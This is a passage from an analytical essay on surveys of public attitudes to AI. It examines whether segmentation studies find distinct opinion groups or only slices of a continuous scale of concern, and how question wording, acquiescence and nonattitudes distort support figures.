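The first two segments are the best evidence for dividing the public into groups. Both consist mostly of men, many of them in technology jobs, and they are about equally excited about AI. But Hopeful Regulators are 22 points more likely to want strong laws, apparently because they have more faith in government: 76% want it to take a direct role in solving problems. They resemble the well-off city dwellers in the 2021 survey by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, who favoured both using AI and regulating it, a combination that a scale of concern can't represent.

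Apart from that, the scale predicts support for strong laws quite well. From the least to the most concerned segment, as in the table, the figures are 48, 70, 69, 81 and 82, which is nearly ascending order.

The segments differ more sharply in how they respond to a mention of China. Diffusion asked how important it was for America to advance AI, and in another version added "before China does". The addition lowered the net figure among Market Optimists from +77 to +44 and raised it among Alarmed Populists from −39 to +2. Each of these segments has only about 200 to 270 members, so the exact numbers are imprecise, but shifts of this size in opposite directions are hard to attribute to chance. If people differed only in their level of concern, one would have to explain why the same three words lower the figure among the least concerned and raise it among the most concerned.

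Diffusion's claims about who belongs to the segments are less convincing. Stone (2025), in *Mapping California's AI Tribes, From Optimists to Alarmed Populists*, writes that Californians do not divide neatly by party or income, and calls the segments cultural tribes. Yet Diffusion's own figures show a demographic gap as wide as almost any gap between the tribes. Among registered voters, college-educated men under 50 were more excited than concerned by 24 points, while women over 50 without a degree were more concerned than excited by 61 points. The segments also differ by party, since only Market Optimists lean Republican.

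The descriptions of the segments are not wholly reliable either. Stone describes the Cautiously Disengaged as civically engaged in general but disengaged on AI, but according to Diffusion's full report, their civic engagement is the lowest of any segment. This discrepancy matters to anyone hoping to mobilise them, since they are the largest group in the state.

The Seismic Foundation, which works on public awareness of AI risk, had the narrower aim of finding people who were both worried about AI and likely to do something about it. In June 2025 it surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) explains the method. Respondents placed themselves between two opposite statements on each of fifteen deliberately polarising subjects. The analysts combined the answers into a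 smaller number of uncorrelated scales, then fitted a Gaussian mixture model. This model works like latent class analysis, except that each group has a bell-shaped spread of scores instead of a set of answer probabilities.

The study produced twenty segments. The Seismic Foundation picked out five whose members are concerned about AI or have jobs exposed to it, and are also ready for civic action. The study's press release, *On the Razor's Edge*, names them as Tech-Positive Urbanites, Globalist Guardians, Anxious Alarmists, Diverse Dreamers and Stressed Strivers, and compares them to "tinder-dry" places in a forest.

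Trippenbach and colleagues describe two of the five segments in detail. Tech-Positive Urbanites are keen users of AI and more willing than average to let it manage their money or mentor their children. They are also twice as likely as the average respondent to think that AI could soon do almost all of their job. World Guardians, apparently a later name for the Globalist Guardians, feel fairly safe in their own jobs and worry about society, so the two groups could sign the same petition for different reasons. Among World Guardians, 57% are concerned about AI decisions in warfare, 49% are concerned about AI replacing human relationships, and 60% think there is too little regulation, more than in any other segment.

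Seismic's five segments are a list of prospects, though, and omit the other fifteen, including whichever ones contain the people who like AI or don't care about it. With about 10,000 respondents and twenty segments, the average segment has 500 members, or around 100 in each country. Any percentage for the Americans in such a segment would have a margin of error of about ten points, even before weighting.

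### Rival stances and combined grievances

People who work on AI policy often sort themselves into camps. Some warn of catastrophe, some regard such warnings as a distraction from bias and surveillance, and others want to build AI faster. A segmentation could find the same camps among the public if they existed there, but asking people about the stances directly is simpler. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, did this in Pulse, a survey of about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025. Roughly half (2,818) rated their agreement with statements on a scale from −3 to +3.

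| Label of the stance | What the statement expressed | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| "Ethics" | Concern about issues such as algorithmic bias and privacy violations | 1.4 |
| "AI poses significant danger" | AI poses severe dangers | 1.2 |
| "Ethics over speculation" | Ethical problems deserve attention ahead of more speculative harms | 1.0 |
| "AI acceleration" | AI development should speed up to gain the benefits, instead of focusing on risks | −0.3 |

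Each person saw only one of the two statements about ethics. People who agreed with either one also tended to agree with the danger statement, even though one of them, "Ethics over speculation", plays down the severe dangers. When Rethink Priorities left out the comparison with those dangers, agreement was higher (1.4 rather than 1.0) and the correlation with the danger statement was stronger. A habit of agreeing with everything can't fully explain these results, because it would also produce positive correlations with "AI acceleration", and those were negative.

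The public does not seem to share the experts' disagreement. Rethink Priorities concludes that most people tend to be concerned about several AI risks at once, which is close to the single-scale view. But a correlation across the whole sample could hide a minority who care about only one risk. The concern is also mild, as 56% of adults in the same survey said they worried about the impact of AI only a little or not at all.

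Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* proposes a different package that extends beyond AI. According to this 2026 presentation, voters see the cost of living and the rise of AI as "one unified threat", in which a system already rigged for the elite uses new technology against them. Blue Rose tests videos partly by how much they raise support for Democrats, and a populist message about AI did well in those tests.

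The claim implies that the people who feel squeezed and cheated are the same people who fear AI. Blue Rose presents no figures that test this. In December 2025, 61% of its respondents said life had become less affordable over the past year, and 64% said that things in America are rigged for the elite. In March 2026, 79% of a different sample were concerned that the government has no plan to protect workers from job losses caused by AI. If both samples represent the same public, at least 43% of Americans must think that the system is rigged and also worry about the missing plan. Many of them may see the two as one threat, but they could equally well see them as separate problems.

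The breakdown by 2024 vote suggests that the two opinions are at least distinct. Among Harris voters, 88% believe that things are rigged, compared with 41% of Trump voters. The gap is smaller on putting help for displaced workers ahead of technology companies' profits, which 67% of Harris voters and 50% of Trump voters support. The answers about jobs are also not quite consistent. In the March survey, 56% were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job within a year because of AI, but only 52% were concerned about such a loss for any reason.

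Trippenbach and colleagues reach a similar conclusion to Blue Rose in a different way. They argue that most people see AI as one of several pressures that make life less stable, rather than as a problem in its own right. Their evidence is that richer people are both more optimistic about AI and more trusting of institutions. This makes a link between distrust of institutions and fear of AI plausible, but establishing it would require showing that individuals who distrust institutions fear AI more than their incomes would predict.

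### Which groups recur

The number of groups varies from study to study, so it is no guide to the structure of opinion. The University of South Carolina's *AI Global Public Opinion Tracker* (2025) divides the American public into two segments, and YouGov's *How do Americans actually feel about AI?* divides it into three. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) found four in Pew data. Diffusion, the company that found five mindsets in California, divides the British public into six in its *UK AI Compass*. The character of the groups is more informative, and the three segmentations described at length above correspond roughly as follows.

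| Type | Bao and colleagues, US, 2020 | Diffusion, California, 2025 | Trippenbach and colleagues, five countries, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly worried | Negative (33%) | Pragmatic Skeptics (14%), Alarmed Populists (19%) | Anxious Alarmists |
| Drawn to AI but wary of it | Ambivalent (29%) | Hopeful Regulators (23%) | Tech-Positive Urbanites |
| Weakly engaged | Ambiguous (8%), indifferent (7%) | Cautiously Disengaged (30%) | None among the five |
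| Mostly enthusiastic | None | Market Optimists (14%) | None among the five |

All three studies found a mostly worried group, which any view of public opinion would predict. (The table puts the Anxious Alarmists in the first row based only on their name.) The single-scale view has no place for the people in the second row, whom all three studies also found. They combine a favourable attitude to AI with a wish for rules or a serious worry. However, they may not be the same people in each study. Bao's ambivalent segment expects great harm, whereas Hopeful Regulators are mainly excited and want the law to keep AI something to be excited about.

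A weakly engaged group also recurs across the studies, with a clear precedent in the Disengaged of the Six Americas, but its members are less alike than the labels suggest. Bao's indifferent segment sees little risk in AI. California's Cautiously Disengaged lack knowledge and interest, but nearly two-thirds of them are concerned about AI. The share of enthusiasts ranges from zero in Bao's public sample to 14% in California and 37% in YouGov's report, which also took account of how people understand and use AI.

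Much of this variation comes from the questions each study asked. Bao and colleagues asked only about risks and benefits, so their method could not have separated Hopeful Regulators from Market Optimists, who differ over government. Diffusion could find populists because it asked about values and worldviews. In the extreme case, the questions create the groups. More in Common's *Britons' attitudes towards technology* sorts the British into four types, which closely match the four possible combinations of opinions on whether technology does more good than harm and whether it should spread further. Those combinations would exist whatever people thought, so the only finding is how many people fall into each.

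More in Common also uses an older set of segments, which divides Britons into seven groups by general outlook. This set is a better test because the analysts did not form the groups from answers about AI, so differences over AI can't be a product of the sorting. Two of the groups, Progressive Activists and Established Liberals, are the most likely to call themselves tech-savvy, yet they disagree about AI. Established Liberals use it at work and at home and want technology to spread as fast as possible, while Progressive Activists use it much less and distrust what governments and big companies do with it. Their disagreement suggests that at least some combinations of views about AI come from people's wider politics.

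No segmentation has found a sizeable group of people who, like the three Burton residents who wanted a ban, fear that AI will end humanity but are relaxed about jobs, privacy and inequality. The closest are California's Alarmed Populists, some of whom talk of AI ending civilisation, but they worry about everything else too. Bao and colleagues could not have found such a group, because none of their ten items mentioned extinction. But the Pulse survey covered both severe and everyday dangers, and people who worried about one kind tended to worry about the other.

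## Whether the groups are real or slices of a scale

Similar segments in several studies are weaker evidence for distinct groups than they seem, because clustering methods return groups even when people's opinions vary smoothly. An analyst who sets k-means to find five clusters gets five, whatever the data look like. Clothing manufacturers similarly sort customers into small, medium and large, although body size varies continuously. Latent class analysis can also find groups in a population that has none, even though it lets the analyst compare models with different numbers of groups.

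### Three groups from one trait

In a hypothetical population, people differ only in how much they worry about AI in general. Worry follows a normal distribution, so most people are near the average, fewer are towards either end, and there are no clumps or gaps. A pollster asks everyone five yes/no questions about different dangers. For each question, a person's probability of saying yes equals the share of the population who worry less than they do. That probability is 50% for someone with average worry, 84% for someone one standard deviation above average and 16% for someone one below. Given that probability, each answer is random and independent of the person's other answers.

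An analyst who knew none of this, but had a very large sample, could fit a latent class model with three groups and get these estimates:

| Group | Share of population | Probability of a yes to each question |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 27.8% | 11.3% |
| Middle | 44.4% | 50.0% |
| High | 27.8% | 88.7% |

The three groups reproduce the answers exactly. One person in six in this population says yes to all five questions, and the model implies the same share:

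0.278 × 0.113⁵ + 0.444 × 0.5⁵ + 0.278 × 0.887⁵ = 0.167

The model is equally accurate for the other 31 combinations of answers, so no test of fit would show anything wrong. The analyst could then use Bayes' rule to sort individuals into groups.

| Number of yeses | Probability of low | Probability of middle | Probability of high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 8% | 0% |
| 1 | 58% | 42% | 0% |
| 2 | 15% | 83% | 2% |
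| 3 | 2% | 83% | 15% |
| 4 | 0% | 42% | 58% |
| 5 | 0% | 8% | 92% |

The boundaries between these groups are arbitrary. People with three yeses fall in the middle group and people with four in the high group, although they differ by only one yes, the same as people with two and three, who are both in the middle group. Many people would still recognise themselves if a press release called the groups the Relaxed, the Undecided and the Alarmed.

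The number of groups depends on how many questions the survey asks, even if the same people answer. Three groups can match the answers to at most five questions of this kind. Seven questions would require four groups and nine would require five, provided the sample was large enough to show that fewer groups didn't fit.

### Why correlations can't settle the matter

The same problem arises with any number of groups. Lubke and Neale (2006), in *Distinguishing Between Latent Classes and Continuous Factors*, credit Bartholomew (1987) with showing that a model with *K* classes and a model with *K* − 1 continuous factors imply covariances of the same structure, at least when answers are continuous. (A covariance is a correlation before the analyst puts the variables on a common scale.)

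With two classes the result takes only a line or two to derive. Suppose a share *π* of the population belongs to one class, and the classes' average answers to question *j* differ by *d*ⱼ. Answers are independent within each class, so any covariance between questions *i* and *j* comes from the difference between the classes, and it equals

*π*(1 − *π*) × *d*ᵢ × *d*ⱼ

In the one-factor model, the covariance is the product of the two questions' loadings, *λ*ᵢ*λ*ⱼ. This matches the two-class formula if each loading *λ*ⱼ equals √(*π*(1 − *π*)) × *d*ⱼ. For example, two equally large classes that differ by 2 points on one question and 1 point on another produce a covariance of 0.25 × 2 × 1 = 0.5, the same as a single trait with loadings of 1 and 0.5. Three classes can differ in two independent ways, so they generally correspond to two factors, though one factor is enough if the classes line up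 as low, middle and high.

A table of correlations therefore can't tell an analyst whether a population contains groups. The full set of answers contains more information, such as whether the distribution is lopsided or has unusually few people in the middle. Lubke and Neale simulated data of known origin to find out whether this information is enough in practice. They judged the competing models partly by the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

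BIC = −2 ln *L* + *p* ln *n*

Here *L* is the likelihood, or how probable the observed answers are under the model, *p* is the number of quantities the model has to estimate, and *n* is the number of respondents. A lower BIC is better. Adding a class always improves the fit, so the second term adds a penalty for each extra quantity, which grows slowly with *n*.

In one simulation, about 200 respondents differed in a single continuous trait and answered ten questions. The average BIC (lower is better) was 5,600 for a model with two classes and 5,383 for a model with three. Anyone who fitted only class models would have chosen three classes, and Lubke and Neale found no obvious warning signs in the output. But the one-factor model had an average BIC of 5,050, and it had the lowest BIC 93% of the time when it was among the candidates.

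The opposite mistake is also possible, because the usual statistics can fail to detect real groups that overlap too much. When the artificial population consisted of two classes 1.5 standard deviations apart, BIC never ranked the two-class model first, and on average it favored a single factor. That factor explained little of the variation in the answers, which would have alerted a careful analyst. When the classes were three standard deviations apart, BIC selected the correct model 97% of the time.

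Large samples don't protect against spurious classes. Lubke and Neale also simulated two classes whose members varied in a continuous trait, and at the largest sample size, an analysis restricted to class models would have accepted four classes. A bigger sample makes it easier to detect that two classes don't fit the data perfectly, and such an analysis can only improve the fit by adding more. National surveys of AI attitudes have thousands of respondents, so they should be especially prone to this problem.

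### Four classes in Pew's data

Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) made the most detailed attempt to find groups in American opinion on AI, in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*. They are civil engineers at Texas State University who wanted to know whether people who fear AI also worry more about road safety. They used a Pew Research Center survey of 5,255 adults from August 2024. Pew drew the respondents from a panel it recruits by randomly sampling addresses.

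Six of the nine questions used to sort respondents asked how concerned they were about a particular risk: bias in AI decisions, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, weaker human connection and job losses. Each had five answers, from "not at all" to "extremely" concerned. The other three asked whether respondents were more excited or more concerned about AI, whether they would trust it to make important decisions, and whether regulation goes too far or not far enough. Latent class analysis produced four classes, which the table lists from least to most concerned.

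| Class | Share | Answers to the six questions about risks | Distrust AI with important decisions | Say regulation does not go far enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | Spread out; 46–63% "not at all" or "not too" concerned | Fewest (38% trust it) | Evenly divided |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | 54–76% "somewhat" concerned | 46% | 44% |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | 48–59% "very" concerned | 68% | 65% |
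| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | 74–94% "extremely" concerned | 79% | 67% |

On the six questions about risks, the four classes differ in how much they worry and hardly at all in what they worry about. The middle column of the table shows that three of the classes consist largely of people who gave the same answer to every question, whether "somewhat", "very" or "extremely". No class worries a great deal about jobs and very little about privacy, or the other way round. This suggests that Americans vary along a single continuum, whereas Rafe and colleagues conclude that they form "qualitatively distinct" groups.

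The names make this regularity harder to see. The "AI Ambivalent" class is the least concerned and the most excited (44% are more excited than concerned), though its name suggests people who are torn, like the ambivalent segment that Bao and colleagues found. None of the questions covered particular benefits, so the analysis could hardly have separated torn people from indifferent ones.

Latent class analysis, as Rafe and colleagues applied it, treats the five answers as unordered categories, so "very concerned" is no closer to "extremely" than to "not at all". If people do vary by degrees, the model can represent this only as a series of classes.

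### What the fit statistics show

Rafe and colleagues fitted models with one to seven classes.

| Classes | BIC | Fall from the previous row | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 114,064 | – | – |
| 2 | 103,665 | 10,399 | 0.853 |
| 3 | 100,067 | 3,598 | 0.817 |
| 4 | 98,939 | 1,128 | 0.819 |
| 5 | 98,252 | 687 | 0.839 |
| 6 | 97,686 | 566 | 0.798 |
| 7 | 97,584 | 102 | 0.789 |

Each additional class adds 31 quantities to estimate, which raises the BIC penalty by about 266 points in a sample this size. Better fit lowered BIC by more than that at every step, so BIC was still falling at seven classes. If the population consisted of four kinds of people whose answers were independent within each kind, BIC should have been lowest at four classes. A continuous trait would produce the pattern in the table, because more and narrower slices always describe it a little better.

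When BIC keeps falling as classes are added, analysts often look for an elbow, the point after which further classes improve it much less. Rafe and colleagues place it at four because the fifth class improved BIC by 39% less than the fourth. But the fourth class improved it by 69% less than the third, and the seventh by 82% less than the sixth, so by the same reasoning one could argue for three classes or six. They also rejected the five-class model because one of its classes held only 1.5% of the sample. Ruling out such small classes is sensible for anyone who needs segments of a workable size, but it doesn't help establish how many kinds of people there are.

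Entropy, in the last column, summarises how clearly the model can assign people to classes. If *p*ᵢₖ is the probability that person *i* belongs to class *k*, then

entropy = 1 − (−Σ *p*ᵢₖ ln *p*ᵢₖ) / (*n* ln *K*)

where the sum covers every person and every class. The result is 1 if the model assigns everybody with certainty and 0 if it can do no better than treat all classes as equally likely for everybody. Dana, the invented respondent who had a 31% chance of being wary and a 69% chance of being relaxed, would score only 0.11 on her own. By convention, analysts regard 0.80 as good, and the four-class model reached 0.819.

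This is a useful check on whether a list of segment members will be accurate, but slices of a single scale can pass it too. The invented population with one smooth trait has an entropy of 0.55 when an analyst sorts it into three groups using answers to five yes/no questions. More questions, or questions with more possible answers, would raise that figure, because each additional answer helps locate a person on the scale.

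The independence assumption allows a more direct test. If the classes fully explained people's answers, the answers to any two questions would be unrelated among people in the same class. Rafe and colleagues compared the actual and predicted combinations of answers for all 36 pairs of questions, and 26 pairs violated the assumption. Answers within a class evidently still vary together, as they would if each class were a section of a scale, containing both more and less worried people.

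Rafe and colleagues attribute the violations to the format of the answers. They describe two blocks of related questions, six with five answer options and three with three, and argue that people respond similarly to questions that look alike. This may well explain some of the violations. However, the blocks contain only 15 and 3 pairs of questions, so at least eight of the 26 violations must involve one question from each block, and a shared format can't explain those. With more than 5,000 respondents, even small violations are easy to detect, so the count alone doesn't show how badly the model fails.

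A scale that worked the same way in both parties would also pass the study's other checks, so they don't distinguish real groups from slices of a scale. The analysis reached the same best solution with anywhere from 50 to 1,000 random starting points. Separate analyses of Republicans and Democrats gave closely matching classes, with an average similarity of 0.96 out of 1. Four classes also reappeared when Rafe and colleagues left out any one question, although the share of one class changed by as much as 8.5 percentage points, which is a lot given that the smallest class's share is 10.6%.

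### Where a single scale fails

Some results in the same study count against a single scale of concern. After forming the classes, Rafe and colleagues compared them on nine questions about driving. On the six questions about local hazards, such as speeding and drivers distracted by phones, the classes more concerned about AI were also more concerned about the roads. The Extreme Alarm class rated every hazard as more serious than the other classes did, and the Concerned Pragmatists came next. But when asked whether AI or humans drive better, the people most worried about AI were less inclined to favour human drivers than the moderately worried were. On a scale from 1 (AI is much better) to 4 (humans are much better), the averages were 2.32 for the AI Ambivalent, 2.64 for the Moderate Skeptics, 2.47 for the Concerned Pragmatists and 2.42 for Extreme Alarm.

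The gap between 2.64 and 2.42 is too large to dismiss as chance, but small for a scale three points long. Rafe and colleagues attribute it to trust, saying the Moderate Skeptics have the second-highest distrust of AI. Their figures contradict this, since 46% of the Moderate Skeptics distrust AI with important decisions, compared with 68% of the Concerned Pragmatists and 79% of Extreme Alarm. They also suggest, more plausibly, that the most alarmed people are also pessimistic about traffic in general. Someone who thinks badly of both AI and human drivers may well rate them about equal. If so, the result would be compatible with a single disposition to worry, because people answering the question are comparing one worry with another.

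Opinion on regulation is harder to fit on the scale. The share who say regulation does not go far enough rises by 21 points from the Moderate Skeptics to the Concerned Pragmatists, but by only two points, which is within the margin of error, from the Concerned Pragmatists to Extreme Alarm. Between those last two groups, distrust rises by another 11 points and the share who are more concerned than excited rises by 19. Support for more regulation levels off at two-thirds, too low for the explanation to be that nearly everyone already backs it. The remaining third of the most alarmed people must have some reason other than low concern for not asking for more regulation, such as doubts about government or uncertainty about what the rules are.

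The correlations between questions suggest the same thing. Rafe and colleagues measured them with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. Pairs of questions about risks had values between 0.33 and 0.45, while the values between opinion on regulation and each of the risks were at most 0.17. The comparison is rough because the questions have different numbers of possible answers, but the gap is large.

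A simple shift along the scale also can't explain the effect of age. With the Concerned Pragmatists as the reference group, people over 65 had about half the odds of being AI Ambivalent and 30% lower odds of being in Extreme Alarm, compared with people aged 30 to 49. If age just made people more worried, older people should be less common at one end of the scale and more common at the other. Their opinions may vary less, or they may be more reluctant to choose the strongest answers.

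However, none of these findings requires distinct groups. Two continuous traits, one for concern about AI and one for wanting government to act, would explain the levelling off equally well. Rafe and colleagues treat evidence against one continuum as evidence for separate kinds of people, but there could be two or three continua and no groups. The 2021 survey by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues supports that possibility, since support for using AI and support for regulating it varied partly independently. On present evidence, the four classes look mainly like slices of a scale of concern, and opinion on regulation looks partly separate.

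### Seismic's twenty components

The same doubts apply to the Seismic Foundation's segments. Trippenbach and colleagues used BIC to choose twenty components for their mixture model. Their paper reports no comparison with a model of continuous traits, so twenty is the best number assuming that components are the right description.

Lubke and Neale point out that mixture models can be used either to identify clusters of people or to approximate a distribution that isn't bell-shaped by adding up several bell curves. The mathematics is the same. Answers to deliberately polarising questions like Seismic's are likely to pile up at the ends or in the middle. A mixture of bell curves would need many components to fit that shape even if the respondents did not fall into groups, and in a sample as large as Seismic's, choosing the model by BIC would permit many components.

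Trippenbach and colleagues built a set of uncorrelated scales from the answers, and the three most important together accounted for 49% of the variation. No single scale could account for even half, so these attitudes clearly have more than one dimension. But the questions covered people's outlook on the world as well as AI, and people can differ along several dimensions without falling into separate groups.

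Whether the groups are real may not matter much for Seismic's purpose of finding worried people who are ready to act. An organisation could find similar people by scoring everybody on concern and readiness to act and inviting those who score high on both, without assuming that World Guardians are a distinct kind of person. The question matters more when a campaigner assumes that everyone in a segment thinks alike, because people near a boundary may resemble those just across it more than they resemble the typical member of their own segment.

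### Tests that could decide

The most direct test, which Lubke and Neale recommend, is to fit class models, factor models and mixtures of the two to the same data. In a factor mixture model, people belong to classes but also vary in a continuous trait within them. If a plain factor model fits best, the classes were slices of a scale. If the factor mixture model fits best, there may be real groups whose members also differ in degree.

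Such a comparison could be close, judging by the numbers that Rafe and colleagues published. Their four-class model estimates 123 parameters and has a log-likelihood (ln *L*) of −48,942. A standard one-trait model for the same nine questions would need 39 parameters: a loading for each question and 30 cut-points between neighbouring answers. It would have a better BIC than the four-class model if its log-likelihood were above roughly −49,300, about halfway between the results for three classes (−49,639) and four. A two-trait model would need 47 parameters and would have to reach a similar log-likelihood. Rafe and colleagues recommend that future studies try models that combine classes with variation within each class.

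Researchers in other fields already make such comparisons. In psychology, *The Latent Structure of Interpersonal Problems* compares dimensional, categorical and hybrid descriptions of the problems people have with each other. In the hybrid description, everyone has a position on three continuous dimensions, and the classes are clusters of people with similar positions. A cluster of this kind is perhaps the most natural meaning of a "real" opinion group, since nobody expects a sharp border around the people who distrust both AI and government.

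*Exploring Sensory Subgroups in Typical Development and Autism Spectrum Development* cites an argument that asking exactly how many subgroups a dataset contains may be ill-posed unless the subgroups are well separated. This would explain why studies of AI attitudes report anywhere from two to twenty segments, even if none of them miscalculated.

Taxometric methods, which psychologists developed to find out whether mental disorders are categories or extremes of normal variation, are another way to look for groups. The analyst orders people by their answers to one set of questions, divides them into successive slices, and calculates the covariance between answers to two other questions within each slice. By the formula above, a slice containing only one group should show no covariance, and an evenly mixed slice should show the most. Two real groups therefore produce a peak in covariance across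 the slices, while a continuous trait produces a roughly level series. The technique works best for testing a single division, such as whether committed opponents of AI stand apart from everyone else, and questions with lopsided answers can create misleading peaks.

A segmentation should also predict something that a simple score doesn't. The climate segments of Maibach and colleagues were better predictors than ideology and demographic variables, but a plain score for worry about global warming would have been a fairer comparison. For AI, an analyst could use a concern score to predict who signs a petition or writes to a legislator, allowing for curved effects like the one for AI drivers, and then test whether adding the segments improves the prediction in a fresh sample. In Diffusion's Californian survey, segments reacted in opposite ways to a mention of China, which is promising, but a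 concern score might predict this too, because the two segments that reacted most clearly are at opposite ends of the scale. Comparing Market Optimists with Hopeful Regulators would be more informative, because they are similarly excited about AI.

Finally, real groups should still appear when the questions change. The classes in the Pew data follow the labels "somewhat", "very" and "extremely" so closely that a pollster who offered eleven points instead of five might well find different classes. A stricter test would give the same respondents two sets of questions, some weeks apart, and count how many fell into the corresponding group both times. This would test scales as well as groups, since neither can explain much about people whose answers change from month to month for no particular reason.

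## The view that many answers are loosely held, and how support figures mislead

Since the 1960s, survey researchers have argued about people whose answers keep changing. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, defined a belief system as a set of ideas and attitudes that constrain one another, and argued that most ordinary citizens have no such system for politics. Converse compared candidates for the US Congress in 1958 with a sample of the public. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (a perfect one), opinions on different domestic issues had an average association of 0.53 among the candidates and 0.23 among the public. Part of that gap may be due to differences in the questions the two groups answered.

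Converse also used a panel survey with interviews in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On whether government should leave housing and electric power to private business, people's 1960 answers matched their 1956 answers about as well as they matched their 1958 answers. Gradual changes of mind would have made the match worse over the longer gap. Converse proposed that a minority had fixed opinions, while everyone else had nonattitudes and answered as if by tossing a coin. If a share *s* of people never change their answer, the rest toss a coin, and yes and no are equally common, the correlation between answers in any two interviews is *s*, however far apart the interviews are.

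Another possible explanation for the pattern is that everybody has a stable opinion but a vague question measures it badly. Random error of that sort would also lower the correlation equally over any interval. The two explanations probably apply to different questions about AI. The four questions about harm from AI in the survey by Bullock and colleagues had an average correlation of about 0.65, which is hard to reconcile with most people answering at random. But few people can have had a view on, say, licensing data centres before a pollster raised it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), which applies Converse's idea to the people who rate chatbot answers, points out that even sophisticated people may lack stable opinions on questions they have never considered.

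People who write about AI look much more like Converse's candidates than the public does. A language model that summarised some 400,000 tweets from about 740 influential accounts sorted the accounts into five camps. One wants better institutions and safety tests, another expects superintelligence to kill everyone and wants a moratorium, and a third wants to build ever larger models. The fourth defends open-source AI and fears concentrated power more than the technology. The fifth doubts that current systems will lead to general intelligence and would rather deal with present harms. In each camp, a forecast about the technology comes with a matching policy. These camps are tidier than reality, because the accounts came from a network around 50 hand-picked ones and a model asked for groups will produce them even where the divisions are unclear. By contrast, Americans in the Pulse survey who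 endorsed one of two rival stances tended to endorse the other as well.

Commentators may be consistent because of social pressure rather than better reasoning. Coppock and Green (2022) found that even political elites lack "dynamic" constraint, meaning that a change in one opinion does not carry over to related ones. Their experiment suggests that elites are consistent partly because others are more likely to criticize them when they are not. Voters rarely face criticism for combinations such as wanting both faster medical AI and a pause.

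### Answers put together during the interview

John Zaller, another American political scientist, proposed in 1992 that people answer survey questions by averaging over whatever considerations come to mind. On this theory, an unstable answer can still reflect real beliefs about the issue. Suppose a respondent named Lena accepts ten arguments about a pause in AI development, six for it and four against. When an interviewer asks about a pause, three of the arguments come to mind at random and she goes with the majority. She will favour the pause in 67% of interviews, and she will give the same answer in any two interviews only 56% of the time, even though she has learned and forgotten nothing in between.

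The wording of a question can also bring an argument to mind. If it reminds Lena of one argument for the pause, and two of her other nine come to mind as before, the chance that she favours it rises to 83%. If it reminds her of one against, the chance falls to 42%. If everyone in a country were like Lena, a pollster could honestly report 83%, 67% or 42% support, depending on the wording, without anybody having changed their mind. The neutral wording, which gives 67%, comes closest to the balance of what people think, but none of the three is the true figure.

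Sometimes there is no such balance to find. In a study published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people whether Congress should repeal the 1975 Public Affairs Act. About a third gave an opinion, although the researchers had invented the act. Far fewer did so when the interviewer first asked whether they had one. *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a 2025 review by Dreksler, Law and colleagues for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), gives a newer example from Ipsos, which regularly adds a made-up politician to its polls. In 2022, 12% of respondents claimed to know a great deal or a fair amount about this person.

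Very small percentages are therefore hard to interpret. Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 American adults in April 2023 and found that 4% considered AI the most likely cause of human extinction. These respondents may have thought hard about the question, or they may have chosen an answer arbitrarily.

### Agreement, pictures of AI and missing options

Some people agree with almost any statement, which can inflate support figures. The 2023 survey behind the index of Bullock and colleagues allows an unusually direct check. According to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, 71% agreed that they supported government regulation that slows AI development, but 37% agreed that they opposed it. These percentages leave out people with no opinion, as Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) explain in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*. The two figures add up to 108%, so at least about 8% of those with an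 opinion agreed with both statements.

If *a* percent of respondents agree with whatever they read, both figures are too high by *a*. We can't determine *a* from the survey, so consistent supporters could be 63% of respondents (if *a* is 8) or 51% (if *a* is 20). But subtracting one figure from the other cancels *a*, so supporters outnumber opponents by 34 points either way, which is a large lead. This makes the lead a better guide than the support figure.

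Other statements leave almost no room for disagreement. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) used the statement that AI "is a technology that requires careful management". Even most AI companies would not disagree with that.

Respondents also differ in what they take "AI" to mean. For *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, Second Raven asked 500 American adults an Ipsos question in October 2025, then had an AI interviewer ask what they had been picturing. Half agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and 20% disagreed. Most had pictured tools such as ChatGPT, but others had pictured search algorithms, fitness trackers or something futuristic. Among those who considered only the effects on individuals, 62% agreed and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who also considered society, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

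This is close to what Zaller's theory predicts. Second Raven expects opinion to sour as more people think about society, but the gap doesn't show that it will. People who already dislike AI may be the ones who bring up jobs and surveillance, in which case prompting everyone else to think about these issues would change opinion less than the gap suggests.

The word used for the technology sometimes affects answers too. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021) found that people credit "artificial intelligence" with more competence than "sophisticated statistical models", but a 2018 survey that Dreksler and colleagues cite found little difference between "AI" and "robots" when people said which applications use them. In January 2023, a Monmouth University poll described AI as computers that can think for themselves, and 9% of Americans expected more good than harm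 from it. Rethink Priorities asked a similar question three months later, and 48% expected more good than harm. Monmouth's description may have made people imagine something hostile, but Rethink Priorities also offered more answer options for degrees of good and harm and used a different kind of sample.

Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at Pew Research Center, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that Pew avoids terms such as "algorithmic bias" and even doubts whether everyone would understand "patterns in data". Pew asks about broad attitudes instead. This keeps the answers meaningful, but researchers can learn little from them about which policies people would accept.

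Pew also often lets people answer "not sure". When it asked Americans whether AI would benefit or harm them personally, 43% said harm, 24% said benefit and 33% were not sure. Yam compares this last group to undecided voters. Most poll questions don't count them. Only 11% of the roughly 1,800 AI questions in the database that Dreksler and colleagues used had a "don't know" option. Someone who doesn't know what to think may still have heard a lot about AI, so *Conditional Values* (2026), which uses the World Values Survey, separates "don't know" from "not heard of AI".

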